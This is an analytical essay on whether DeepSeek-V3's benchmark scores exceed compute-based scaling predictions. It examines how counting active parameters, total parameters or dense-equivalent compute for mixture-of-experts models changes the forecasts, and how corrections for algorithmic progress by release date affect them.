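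Reading comprehension is the real exception. Llama beat DeepSeek-V3 by 5.5 points on RACE-High and 7.1 on RACE-Middle. DeepSeek-V2, with less than a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute, also beat it on both, scoring 52.6% and 73.1%. DeepSeek-V3's 51% on RACE-High leaves room for improvement, so a ceiling can't explain these results. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report doesn't discuss them.

DeepSeek also measured how well each base model predicts text from the Pile, a public collection of writing, in bits per byte. Lower is better, and the measure is closely related to training loss. Llama 3.1 405B got 0.542, DeepSeek-V3 0.548, DeepSeek-V2 0.606 and Qwen2.5 72B 0.638. DeepSeek-V3 almost matched Llama at predicting text but clearly beat it on mathematics and code. Qwen2.5 72B predicted the text worst of the four but still beat Llama on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval. The mix of training text probably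 matters a great deal here, because a developer that trains on more mathematics and code gets higher scores on tests of those subjects without necessarily predicting ordinary English any better.

Compute alone can't produce this pattern, because every test in the table involves the same base models and the same training runs. DeepSeek-V3's residual varies by test, and GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 are both the kind of test it did well on.

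MMLU-Pro also allows a rough comparison with the capability boundary that Zhang and colleagues fitted to leaderboard scores. At DeepSeek-V3's compute, that boundary lies somewhere between 56% and about 73%. DeepSeek-V3's base model scored 64.4% on a test with five worked examples, like the leaderboard's, so it isn't clear whether the model crossed the boundary. On GPQA, the 57% that Epoch AI measured is far above the boundary's likely 42% to 48%, but the leaderboard's test differs from Epoch AI's. The limit calculated from the reference models is a fairer comparison because it is based on Epoch AI's own test. DeepSeek-V3 scored above that limit on GPQA Diamond, by 57% to 53%, and matched it at 65% on MATH Level 5, or fell a little below it after the correction.

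### Tests near the ceiling

In DeepSeek's tests, DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B, 88.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 87.2% for GPT-4o. These scores are within 1.4 points of one another, while the same models' GPQA Diamond scores range from 49.9% to 65.0%. Because every strong model scores close to 88% on MMLU, the test can't show a 20-point gap between them, however much they really differ.

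Part of this is arithmetic, since a measured score can be at most 18 points above a prediction of 82%. The real maximum is lower because some of MMLU's listed answers are wrong, and a perfect model would lose points on those questions. DeepSeek also ran MMLU-Redux, a version with corrected labels. The questions that high-scoring models still get wrong are the hardest ones, so the same improvement adds fewer points near the top of the scale than in the middle.

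One way to allow for this is to compare the odds, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones. For the base models, DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B by 2.7 points on MMLU and 11.6 on MMLU-Pro, so its lead in points was more than four times as large on the harder test. Its odds were 25% better on MMLU (6.75 against 5.41) and 62% better on MMLU-Pro (1.81 against 1.12), so its lead in odds was about two and a half times as large. The ceiling hid some of DeepSeek-V3's lead on MMLU, but the lead was smaller there even after allowing for that.

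The table repeats the calculation for several benchmarks, using the four-model line from DeepSeek's own tests, and adds the share of the predicted wrong answers that DeepSeek-V3 got right.

| Test | Predicted score | Measured score | Residual | Share of predicted errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6% | 59.1% | +16.5 | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.0% | 75.9% | +9.9 | 29% |
| MMLU | 82.1% | 88.5% | +6.4 | 36% |
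| MATH-500 | 69.8% | 90.2% | +20.4 | 68% |

In points, the residual for MMLU is well under half of the residual for GPQA Diamond. However, the share of errors removed is slightly higher for MMLU than for GPQA Diamond, and about the same for MMLU-Pro as for GPQA Diamond. By this measure, DeepSeek-V3 beat the trend by a similar proportion on these three tests of knowledge and science, and by far more on MATH-500, which tests competition mathematics, where developers' training data and methods were changing fastest.

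## Counting active parameters, total parameters or dense-equivalent compute

The residuals of 23 points on GPQA Diamond and 36 on MATH Level 5 are based on DeepSeek-V3's active parameter count, which excludes the 634 billion parameters not used for any given token. Counting all stored parameters in the compute figure reduces the residuals to about 9 and 20 points, which are typical errors for trend lines like these. Dense-equivalent compute, the amount a dense model would need to reach the same training loss, gives residuals in between.

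### What the total count measures

Applying the rule of six operations per parameter per token to every stored parameter gives

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Counting total parameters gives a compute estimate 18 times the one from active parameters and about 1.6 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's chips can't have done that much arithmetic in the published hours. The total count treats every expert as if it had processed all 14.8 trillion tokens, but with 8 of 256 experts active per token, an average expert processes one token in 32, or about 460 billion.

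The total parameter count may still be informative about capability, because parameters that are idle for one token can be useful for the next. An expert that mostly receives computer code can specialise in code, and it adds no arithmetic when the text is about chemistry.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, analysed this kind of gain in a very simple setting, where each expert always gives the same constant answer and the router decides which answers to combine. They compared this with a model that gives one fixed answer to every input. For a smoothly varying target, routing lowers the limit on the worst error by a factor of

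⌊(M / K)^(1/d)⌋,

where M is the number of experts, K is the number active for each input, d is the number of quantities that describe an input, and the brackets mean rounding down. With DeepSeek-V3's 256 experts and 8 active, M / K is 32. If one number describes each input, the limit falls by a factor of 32. With five numbers it only halves, and with six or more this formula guarantees no gain at all. So adding experts can improve a model without adding arithmetic per token, but there is no reason to expect 18 times the parameters to be worth 18 times the compute.

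### Refitting with total parameters

A fair refit also has to recalculate the reference models' compute. Three of the 20 GPQA Diamond models are known MoE models, and so is one of the 12 MATH Level 5 models, DeepSeek-V2.5. GPT-4 may also be one, but OpenAI hasn't published its design, so the refit leaves its compute unchanged. The table uses token counts from Epoch AI's notes and Databricks' figure of 132 billion total parameters for DBRX.

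| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Active count (10²⁴ FLOP) | Total count (10²⁴ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 36 billion | 132 billion | 12 trillion | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 236 billion | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 21 billion | 236 billion | 10.2 trillion | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 21 billion | 236 billion | 14.2 trillion | 1.8 | 20.1 |
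| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 | 59.6 |

With these totals, the least-squares line for GPQA Diamond becomes

score = 25.6 + 12.7 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴),

which predicts 48.1% for DeepSeek-V3, with a prediction error of 7.9 points. The measured 57% is 8.9 points higher, or 1.1 prediction errors. For MATH Level 5 the new line predicts 45.2%, with a prediction error of 15.4 points. The measured 65% is 19.8 points higher, or 1.3 prediction errors. Subtracting the four points that probably come from Epoch AI's newer testing software brings that down to about one.

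The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B also looks less strange. Counting total parameters makes DeepSeek-V3 the larger run, and the new line predicts a 2.5-point lead on GPQA Diamond, compared with six points in Epoch AI's tests. On MATH Level 5, the line predicts a lead of only about three points. The measured lead was 20 points if Llama's 45% comes from the older table used for the fit, or 15 with Epoch AI's current score for Llama.

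#### Why the slope now matters

Under the active count, DeepSeek-V3's training compute was in the middle of the reference models' range, so an error in the slope had little effect on the prediction. Under the total count, it exceeds that of every reference model, the highest of which is Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek-V3 is now 1.18 orders of magnitude above the log-scale average for the GPQA Diamond models, compared with 0.055 under the active count. Each extra point of slope therefore adds about 1.2 points to the prediction. The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 18, which alone gives predictions from 41% to 55%.

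The table repeats the earlier exclusions using total parameter counts. Two of its rows use the total count only for DeepSeek-V3 and the active count for the reference models, which is inconsistent but easy to do by accident.

| Benchmark and choice | Models | Slope (points per tenfold) | Predicted score | Prediction error | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all MoE models recounted | 20 | 12.7 | 48.1% | 7.9 | +8.9 |
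| GPQA Diamond, only DeepSeek-V3 recounted | 20 | 10.8 | 47.4% | 9.6 | +9.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, models at or above 10²⁴ FLOP | 14 | 8.5 | 45.3% | 6.2 | +11.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, without the below-chance scores | 17 | 8.0 | 44.8% | 5.6 | +12.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, without guessed compute | 17 | 14.7 | 51.7% | 8.1 | +5.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, without earlier DeepSeek models | 17 | 11.8 | 47.0% | 8.7 | +10.0 |
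| GPQA Diamond, S-curve with a 25% floor | 20 | – | 55% | 11 | +2 |
| MATH Level 5, all MoE models recounted | 12 | 13.8 | 45.2% | 15.4 | +19.8 |
| MATH Level 5, only DeepSeek-V3 recounted | 12 | 10.5 | 42.6% | 17.4 | +22.4 |
| MATH Level 5, models at or above 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 | 9.8 | 42.4% | 17.3 | +22.6 |
| MATH Level 5, without guessed compute | 10 | 19.3 | 54.8% | 13.8 | +10.2 |

For GPQA Diamond, the predictions now run from 45% to 55%. They would start at 42% if an analyst used the active-count line for models above 10²⁴ FLOP and recounted only DeepSeek-V3. With the active count, similar choices moved the prediction by about six points. Choosing an S-curve over a straight line makes the largest difference. The S-curve's prediction was about a point below the straight line's when DeepSeek-V3's compute fell within the range of the reference models, and it is now seven points above because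 the S-curve steepens where the data end. No reference model scored above 51%, so the data can't show which shape is right.

#### Whether total parameters fit the data better

On GPQA Diamond, the total parameter count explains 56% of the variation in the reference scores, and the active count explains about 39%. On MATH Level 5, the total count explains 31% and the active count 17%. This looks like evidence that stored parameters matter, but it comes from very few models.

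DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were about 14 points above the old GPQA Diamond line, and both are now within about three points of the new one. DBRX went from about 3 points below the old line to 8 below the new one. The improvement in fit therefore comes entirely from two DeepSeek models, which may be one model that Epoch AI tested under two names. The data are consistent with stored parameters raising scores, but they are equally consistent with DeepSeek training unusually good models whose scores happen to fall close to the line when their idle parameters are counted.

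### Measuring what extra experts are worth

Controlled experiments can separate the two ideas because one team trains all the models on the same data and varies only the design. Researchers usually train a hundred or more small models that differ in size, number of experts and number of training tokens, and record each model's final training loss. They then choose a formula for the loss and fit its constants to the measurements. They do the same for dense models. To find an MoE model's dense-equivalent compute, they calculate its loss from the first formula, then solve the dense formula for the compute that would reach that loss.

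Results differ a great deal, and most of the disagreement is about how the gain changes with scale.

#### Experiments with a fixed amount of text

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) fitted the first broad law of this kind in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*. They trained 168 models in six sizes, with 2 to 512 experts and dense models for comparison. The law gives an "effective parameter count", the size of a dense model that would perform equally well. For example, a model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts matches a dense model with roughly 50 million.

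The gain shrinks as models grow. It disappears at about 900 billion active parameters for the best of their three routing methods and at about 85 billion for the other two. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion, which is below both. With 37 billion active parameters and 18 experts, which roughly matches DeepSeek-V3's ratio of total to active parameters, the formula for the best method gives an effective size of about 53 billion, a gain of only 1.4 times.

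The weakness of this estimate is that Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used to train DeepSeek-V3. They warn that their numbers hold only at that token count and expect the point where the gain disappears to rise with more training.

#### Experiments that vary the amount of text

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, argued that the fixed token count caused the shrinking gain. (This is a different study from the Apple one on predicting accuracy.) An MoE model needs longer training than a dense one before its advantage shows, so a large MoE model that stops at 130 billion tokens is badly undertrained. They trained more than 100 models with up to 3.7 billion parameters, on 16 to 130 billion tokens, and also varied the size of the experts. In their law the loss is

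L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1 / G^0.58) / N^0.115 + 30.8 / D^0.147,

where N is the total number of parameters, D is the number of tokens and G is the granularity, meaning how many times smaller each expert is than the layer it replaces. The 0.47 is the error that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The middle term falls as the model grows, and the last one falls as it sees more text.

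Under this law, with every setting at its best value, an MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches a dense one trained with 20 times as much, and the factor exceeds 40 above 10²⁵ FLOP. Those gains can't apply to DeepSeek-V3. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues fixed the ratio of stored to active expert parameters at 64 in their main experiments, while DeepSeek-V3 stores only 18 times as many parameters as it uses. They also assumed that a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense model of the same total size. If that is right, the compute calculated from total parameters is a ceiling on dense-equivalent compute. A 40-fold gain would put DeepSeek-V3 at 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the ceiling.

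In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) fitted one formula to dense and MoE models, using more than 280 runs with up to 2.7 billion active parameters. They found larger savings from MoE with more experts and with more compute. By their formula, the best MoE model for a given compute budget has fewer active parameters than the best dense model and trains on more tokens. At 10²² FLOP, the best dense model has 18.8 billion parameters and trains on 89 billion tokens, while the best model with 32 experts has 12.2 billion active parameters and trains on 137 billion. DeepSeek-V3 goes much further in the same direction, with 400 training tokens per active parameter, compared with about 39 for Llama 3.1 405B.

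Other studies found an effect in the same direction. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, 2025) cites *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) as showing that larger, sparser models do better for a fixed amount of compute. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that, at every compute budget tested, making the model sparser raised the optimal number of total parameters, lowered the optimal number of active parameters and lowered the loss.

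Researchers agree less on what a scaling law should include. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier laws, lists only two as including both total and active parameters, and proposes a new law that uses both.

### Converting DeepSeek-V3's compute

Tian and colleagues offer the most direct way to convert a particular model. They define efficiency leverage as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the MoE model needs. A value of 2 means that the MoE model gets there with half the compute. From more than 300 trained models they fitted the formula

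leverage = Â^(a + d log C + γ (log G)² + β log G),

with a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. Here C is the MoE model's compute. The activation ratio A is the share of a layer's experts that process each token, and Â is A plus 0.0163, a small correction that limits the benefit of having very few active experts. G is twice the width of the model divided by the width of an expert, which is half the value in the 2024 definition.

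The paper doesn't give the bases of its logarithms. Using base 10 for compute and base 2 for granularity reproduces its main result, a leverage of just over 7 at 10²² FLOP. These bases also put the best granularity at about 11, within the reported range of 8 to 12.

For DeepSeek-V3 the steps are:

1. In each MoE layer, 8 routed experts and 1 shared expert out of 257 process a token, so A = 9 / 257 = 0.035 and Â = 0.051.
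2. The model is 7,168 numbers wide and each expert 2,048, so G = 2 × 7,168 / 2,048 = 7, and its base-2 logarithm is 2.81.
3. The active count is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, whose base-10 logarithm is 24.5, so a + d log C = 1.23 − 1.87 = −0.64.
4. The two granularity terms are 0.13 and −0.33, so the whole exponent is −0.83.
5. The leverage is 0.051^−0.83, or about 12.

The dense-equivalent compute is therefore about 12 × 3.3 × 10²⁴ = 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly the same as Llama 3.1 405B used. Tian and colleagues describe their compute measure in terms of a forward pass, which could mean that C should be a third as large. The leverage would then be slightly lower, at 10.6.

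#### How far to trust the factor of 12

DeepSeek-V3's design is well within the range Tian and colleagues tested, which covered activation ratios from 0.8% to 100% and granularities from 2 to 16. But their experiments stopped at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 used roughly 11,000 times as much. In their formula, leverage grows with compute. A model with DeepSeek-V3's design would have a leverage of only 4.8 at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the increase from 4.8 to 12 is extrapolation.

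In one larger check, they trained Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, both on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by only about 0.01, although the MoE model used about a seventh of the compute, as the formula had predicted. The MoE run used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/640 of DeepSeek-V3's training compute.

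Suppose that the loss above its minimum falls as a power of compute for both kinds of model. The MoE model's gain then keeps growing with compute if its loss has the larger exponent, but stays a fixed factor if the exponents are equal and only the constants in front differ. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) discusses when adding experts mainly changes the constants and leaves the exponents alone. In that case, a factor nearer 5 would be the better guess for DeepSeek-V3. A power law that holds over two tenfold increases in compute may not hold over four more, so this evidence doesn't strongly favor either 5 or 12.

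The 2024 law provides a cross-check, though a rough one. With N = 671 billion, D = 14.8 trillion and G = 14, it gives a loss of

0.47 + 0.81 + 0.36 = 1.64.

Under the matching dense formula, the model that reaches that loss with the least compute has about 290 billion parameters and trains on about 12 trillion tokens. This takes 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 6.5 times the compute calculated from DeepSeek-V3's active parameters. A dense model with all 671 billion parameters active would reach a lower loss, 1.56, so counting total parameters gives an upper bound on dense-equivalent compute here.

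However, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted the law to models with a much higher ratio of stored to active parameters than DeepSeek-V3 has. An analyst who instead matched DeepSeek-V3 to those models by its active parameters, and assumed it had as many stored parameters as their ratio implies, would get a gain of about 19, just over the ceiling. Rounding in the published constants could also change either result by as much as half. The law is compatible with a gain of 12 but doesn't establish that value.

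A test on real text weakly supports the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 predicted the Pile almost as well as Llama 3.1 405B, so if the Pile were a neutral test, DeepSeek-V3's dense-equivalent compute would be a little below Llama's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But DeepSeek-V2 predicted the Pile better than Qwen2.5 72B, which used nearly eight times as much compute, so the developers' choice of training text probably affects the result.

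### Predicting scores from dense-equivalent compute

A dense-equivalent figure belongs on a line fitted to dense models. Leaving out the known MoE models gives

score = 25.7 + 12.8 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴) for GPQA Diamond, from 17 models, and

score = 20.8 + 12.5 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴) for MATH Level 5, from 11 models.

This avoids converting the other MoE models, each of which would need its own uncertain conversion factor. The table puts DeepSeek-V3 on these lines at each estimate of its compute.

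| Estimate of the gain over a dense model | Gain | Compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond prediction | Residual | MATH Level 5 prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (active count) | 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 32% | +25 | 27% | +38 |
| Effective parameter count, from runs on 130 billion tokens | 1.4 | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 34% | +23 | 29% | +36 |
| Efficiency leverage at the edge of the experiments | 4.8 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 41% | +16 | 36% | +29 |
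| Fine-grained law, matched by total parameters | 6.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 43% | +14 | 38% | +27 |
| Efficiency leverage at DeepSeek-V3's own compute | 12 | 3.9 × 10²⁵ | 46% | +11 | 41% | +24 |
| Total count, as a ceiling | 18 | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 48% | +9 | 43% | +22 |

If the gain is between 5 and 12, the MoE design accounts for about 9 to 14 points of the 25-point miss on GPQA Diamond, or roughly a third to a half. The remaining 11 to 16 points equal 1.3 to 2.0 prediction errors. On MATH Level 5, the design accounts for a smaller share, about 8 to 13 of 38 points. If the ceiling holds, a straight-line fit cannot remove the whole miss on either benchmark, however the idle parameters are credited.

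The prediction errors of about 8 and 15 points don't include uncertainty in the gain, but raising the gain from 5 to 12 changes the predicted score by only about five points, less than the prediction error on either test.

Most of these estimates also break the rule of using only what a forecaster could have known in December 2024. Tian and colleagues published in July 2025. A forecaster at the time would have had the 2022 law and the 2024 one, so the defensible predictions for GPQA Diamond would have been 34% or 43%, depending on which of them the forecaster believed. (Taking the headline gain of 40 at face value would have given about 53%, close to the measured score, but for a bad reason.)

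Matching the training loss doesn't guarantee matching benchmark scores either. Ling-mini-beta, an MoE model, and its dense counterpart had nearly equal losses, but the MoE model scored higher on MATH (29.8% against 23.7%) and lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7% against 48.0%). Their averages over all the tests were close, at 45.5% and 44.0%. Their GPQA scores, 27.3% and 24.8%, are too close to chance to be informative. The gaps of 6 points on MATH and 12 on BBH are about as large as the residuals that remain for DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA Diamond.

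The active count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations is correct, because DeepSeek used that many operations to train the model. Replacing it with a dense-equivalent figure of 3.9 × 10²⁵ attributes part of DeepSeek-V3's unexpectedly high score to a design that gets more from each operation. An MoE design isn't enough by itself to beat the prediction, since DBRX scored slightly below the active-count line. DBRX stores less than four times as many parameters as it uses for each token, so its gain in compute efficiency is probably less than fourfold.

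### Which count other people use

Epoch AI counts active parameters for both DBRX and the DeepSeek models. The scaling-law papers also measure compute this way, even when their loss formulas include total parameters. Ludziejewski and colleagues set the compute budget equal to six times the active parameters times the tokens, and Tian and colleagues count only the experts that the router selects.

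The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the computation used to train a model, so the active-parameter count is the relevant one. The total-parameter count includes operations that were never performed. Counting active parameters puts DeepSeek-V3 at about a third of the threshold, or 40% including the attention arithmetic that the simple rule omits. Counting total parameters puts it at six times the threshold. Its dense-equivalent compute is also above the threshold, unless the gain over a dense model is less than a factor of three.

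So a threshold on operations performed is more lenient towards MoE models than towards dense models of similar ability. Counting total parameters instead would overcorrect. If DeepSeek had doubled the number of routed experts to 512 and still sent each token to eight of them, the total count would have almost doubled, but the arithmetic per token would hardly have changed. Tian and colleagues' formula gives that design a leverage of about 17 instead of 12, so the dense-equivalent compute would have risen by about 40%. That corresponds to about two points on the GPQA Diamond line for dense models.

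## Correcting for release date

DeepSeek-V3 came out about nine months after the average reference model. A curve fitted to compute alone predicts the same score for a model from mid-2023 and one from December 2024 if both used the same number of operations. Developers improved their methods during that time, so a curve fitted to older models should underpredict the score of a later one. This can happen quickly. Llama 3.1 70B scored 7 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Llama 3 70B, which used the same compute and came out three months earlier.

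Researchers call this effect algorithmic progress and usually express it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Correcting for it at the best-known recent rate raises the GPQA Diamond prediction by about 6 points, which leaves about 17 points of the 23-point miss. At the top of the published range, the correction is about 14 points.

### One capability score from many benchmarks

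A single benchmark is a poor tool for measuring progress over several years, because models soon reach its ceiling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is the S-curve 1 / (1 + e^−z). A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If the steepness is 2 and the model is 0.5 units above the difficulty, it scores σ(1), or 73%.

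A computer then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Two models can be compared even if nobody ran them on the same test, as long as other models link the tests. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k × log(F) + b.

The logarithm is natural. The constant k measures how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues first estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. They had enough data for three families, LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for every model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models.

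If b rises by 0.297 in a year, log(F) can fall by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 without any loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, a developer needs about one-sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability.

### Why the rate is so uncertain

The range around that figure runs from 1 to 50, mostly because of k. Each family gives a different answer:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute (95% range) |
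|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7 to 50) |

A small k increases the estimated saving in compute in two ways. Extra compute explains less of the improvement in leading models, so the method attributes more of it to b. Because k also divides b in the exponent, each unit of b converts to a larger saving. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 has such a low k and are suspicious of the value, but they had no strong reason to exclude the model. The estimate of k uses only twelve models, four from each family.

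Estimating k from all models with known compute, instead of within families, gives 0.22 and a rate of only 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. That k is probably too high, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gain from better methods to compute. Regressing capability on both compute and release date gives a rate of 20 times a year.

Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) lists the main published estimates and gives a best guess of 10 a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The article acknowledges that this guess looks odd, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart and a factor of 10 a year would make DeepSeek-V3's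 methods about a million times as efficient, although the two designs don't look that different. It suggests that better training data accounts for much of the gain, and that some improvements save more compute in larger runs.

### The corrected prediction

The average release date of the 20 GPQA Diamond reference models is 8.8 months before DeepSeek-V3's. Over nine months, a sixfold yearly saving comes to

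6^(9/12) = 3.8.

DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP should therefore have been as effective as 3.8 times that amount used to train the average reference model. At the fitted slope of 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, this adds 10.8 × log₁₀(3.8), or 6.3 points, to the predicted score. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Yearly fall in compute | Saving over nine months | Points added | Corrected prediction | Remaining residual |
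|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 0 | 33.7% | +23 |
| 3× | 2.3× | 3.9 | 37.6% | +19 |
| 6× | 3.8× | 6.3 | 40.0% | +17 |
| 10× | 5.6× | 8.1 | 41.8% | +15 |
| 20× | 9.5× | 10.6 | 44.3% | +13 |
| 50× | 19× | 13.8 | 47.5% | +9.5 |

The prediction error is still 8.6 points, so the remaining residual is about twice the prediction error at the central rate and about equal to it at the fastest. Eliminating the residual would require a rate of roughly 700-fold a year.

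A forecaster in December 2024 couldn't have used Ho and colleagues' figure, which came out almost a year later. The best-known estimate at the time, Epoch AI's threefold a year for pretraining, gives a prediction of about 38%.

The MATH Level 5 reference models are slightly newer, released on average 7.6 months before DeepSeek-V3. A sixfold rate adds 5 points and a fiftyfold rate adds 11, so 24 to 31 points of the 36-point miss remain.

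### Fitting the date directly

The reference data also allow a fit that uses no outside rate at all. Least squares can handle two variables as easily as one, so this fit uses compute and release date together. For the 20 GPQA Diamond models it gives

score = 37.9 + 9.8 × log₁₀(C / 10²⁴) + 1.05 × m,

where m is the release date in months relative to DeepSeek-V3's, so it is negative for every reference model. At equal compute, scores rose by about 12.6 points a year. The formula predicts 43% for DeepSeek-V3, which leaves a residual of 14 points. Everything in the fit predates DeepSeek-V3, so a forecaster in December 2024 could have made this prediction.

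Correcting for release date lowered the slope for compute only slightly, from 10.8 to 9.8, because compute and release date are almost uncorrelated in these data. Leaving out the date had mainly affected the height of the line, which reflected the typical methods of early 2024.

| Benchmark and choice | Models | Points per tenfold compute | Points per year | Predicted score | Prediction error | Residual | Implied yearly fall in compute |
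|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all models | 20 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 43.0% | 8.7 | +14 | 20× |
| GPQA Diamond, without below-chance scores | 17 | 5.7 | 12.2 | 44.8% | 5.0 | +12 | 140× |
| GPQA Diamond, without earlier DeepSeek models | 17 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 39.7% | 8.0 | +17 | 7× |
| MATH Level 5, all models | 12 | 14.6 | 31.5 | 49.0% | 11.8 | +16 | 140× |
| MATH Level 5, without DeepSeek-V2.5 | 11 | 15.4 | 28.5 | 46.0% | 11.8 | +19 | 70× |

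On GPQA Diamond, the yearly gain stays between about 10 and 13 points, while the implied yearly fall in compute ranges from 7-fold to 140-fold. The compute saving is also less stable in Ho and colleagues' results, where it varies by a factor of 5 between families, compared with about 1.5 for the yearly rise in b. So for predicting a score, it is safer to estimate how many points a year of progress adds than how much compute it saves.

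Correcting for release date matters far more on MATH Level 5, where it cuts the residual from 36 points to 16. Subtracting the four points that probably come from Epoch AI's newer testing software leaves about 12, or one prediction error. Compute alone explained 17% of the variation in these scores, and adding the date raises that to 65%. Much of the improvement depends on the two newest models, Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V2.5, which both scored high. It is also uncertain because the fit estimates three numbers from only 12 models, but it is consistent with how quickly competition mathematics scores were rising in 2024.

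The date correction is uncertain on GPQA Diamond too. The 95% range for the yearly gain is 1 to 24 points. DeepSeek-V3 is also five months newer than the newest GPQA Diamond reference model, so the correction extends the trend beyond its data. Because of this uncertainty, the prediction error stays at about 8.7 points even though including the date reduces the typical scatter from 8.4 to 7.6.

### Llama 3.1 405B again

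The average reference model mixes good and bad training runs, which a comparison with one strong model partly avoids. Llama 3.1 405B is five months older than DeepSeek-V3 and used about 11.5 times as much compute. A sixfold yearly saving in compute amounts to a factor of 2.1 over five months, which reduces Llama's advantage to about 5.5 times. At the fitted slope, Llama should still have scored 8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 on GPQA Diamond. It scored 6 points lower, so the prediction is off by 14 points, compared with 17 before the correction.

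Even if developers improved fiftyfold a year, Llama would still have more than twice the effective compute, and the swing would be 10 points. The two models would have equal effective compute only if developers improved about 350-fold a year. On MATH Level 5, correcting for sixfold improvement a year reduces the swing from 26 points to 23.

On GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1 405B scored 6 points above the line based on compute alone and 3 points above the line that includes release date. These results don't support the possible objection that Meta used its compute badly, at least by the standard of the other reference models. A commenter on Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) wrote that people widely believe Meta did.

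### On trend or ahead of it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling by about 4 times a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were most of a year old, so a model of the same quality should by then have cost 3 to 4 times less. He judged DeepSeek-V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so a cost about 8 times lower would have been normal. Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" and DeepSeek's published cost was $5.6 million, so the difference was less than 8 times unless Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million.

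The argument depends on that factor of 2, which is Amodei's own rough guess. He supports it by writing that Sonnet was still ahead in many internal and external tests and much better at real-world coding. But on GPQA Diamond the two models were about level, at 57% for DeepSeek-V3 and 56% and 58% for the two versions of Sonnet in Epoch AI's table. If Sonnet cost $30 million, DeepSeek matched its score for 5.4 times less money, 7 to 10 months later by Amodei's estimate. That implies that costs fell by a factor of roughly 8 to 18 a year, well above his estimate of 4. This calculation is rough because Anthropic hasn't published the cost and the two companies may have paid different prices for computing. Amodei also runs a competitor, and he wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips to China.

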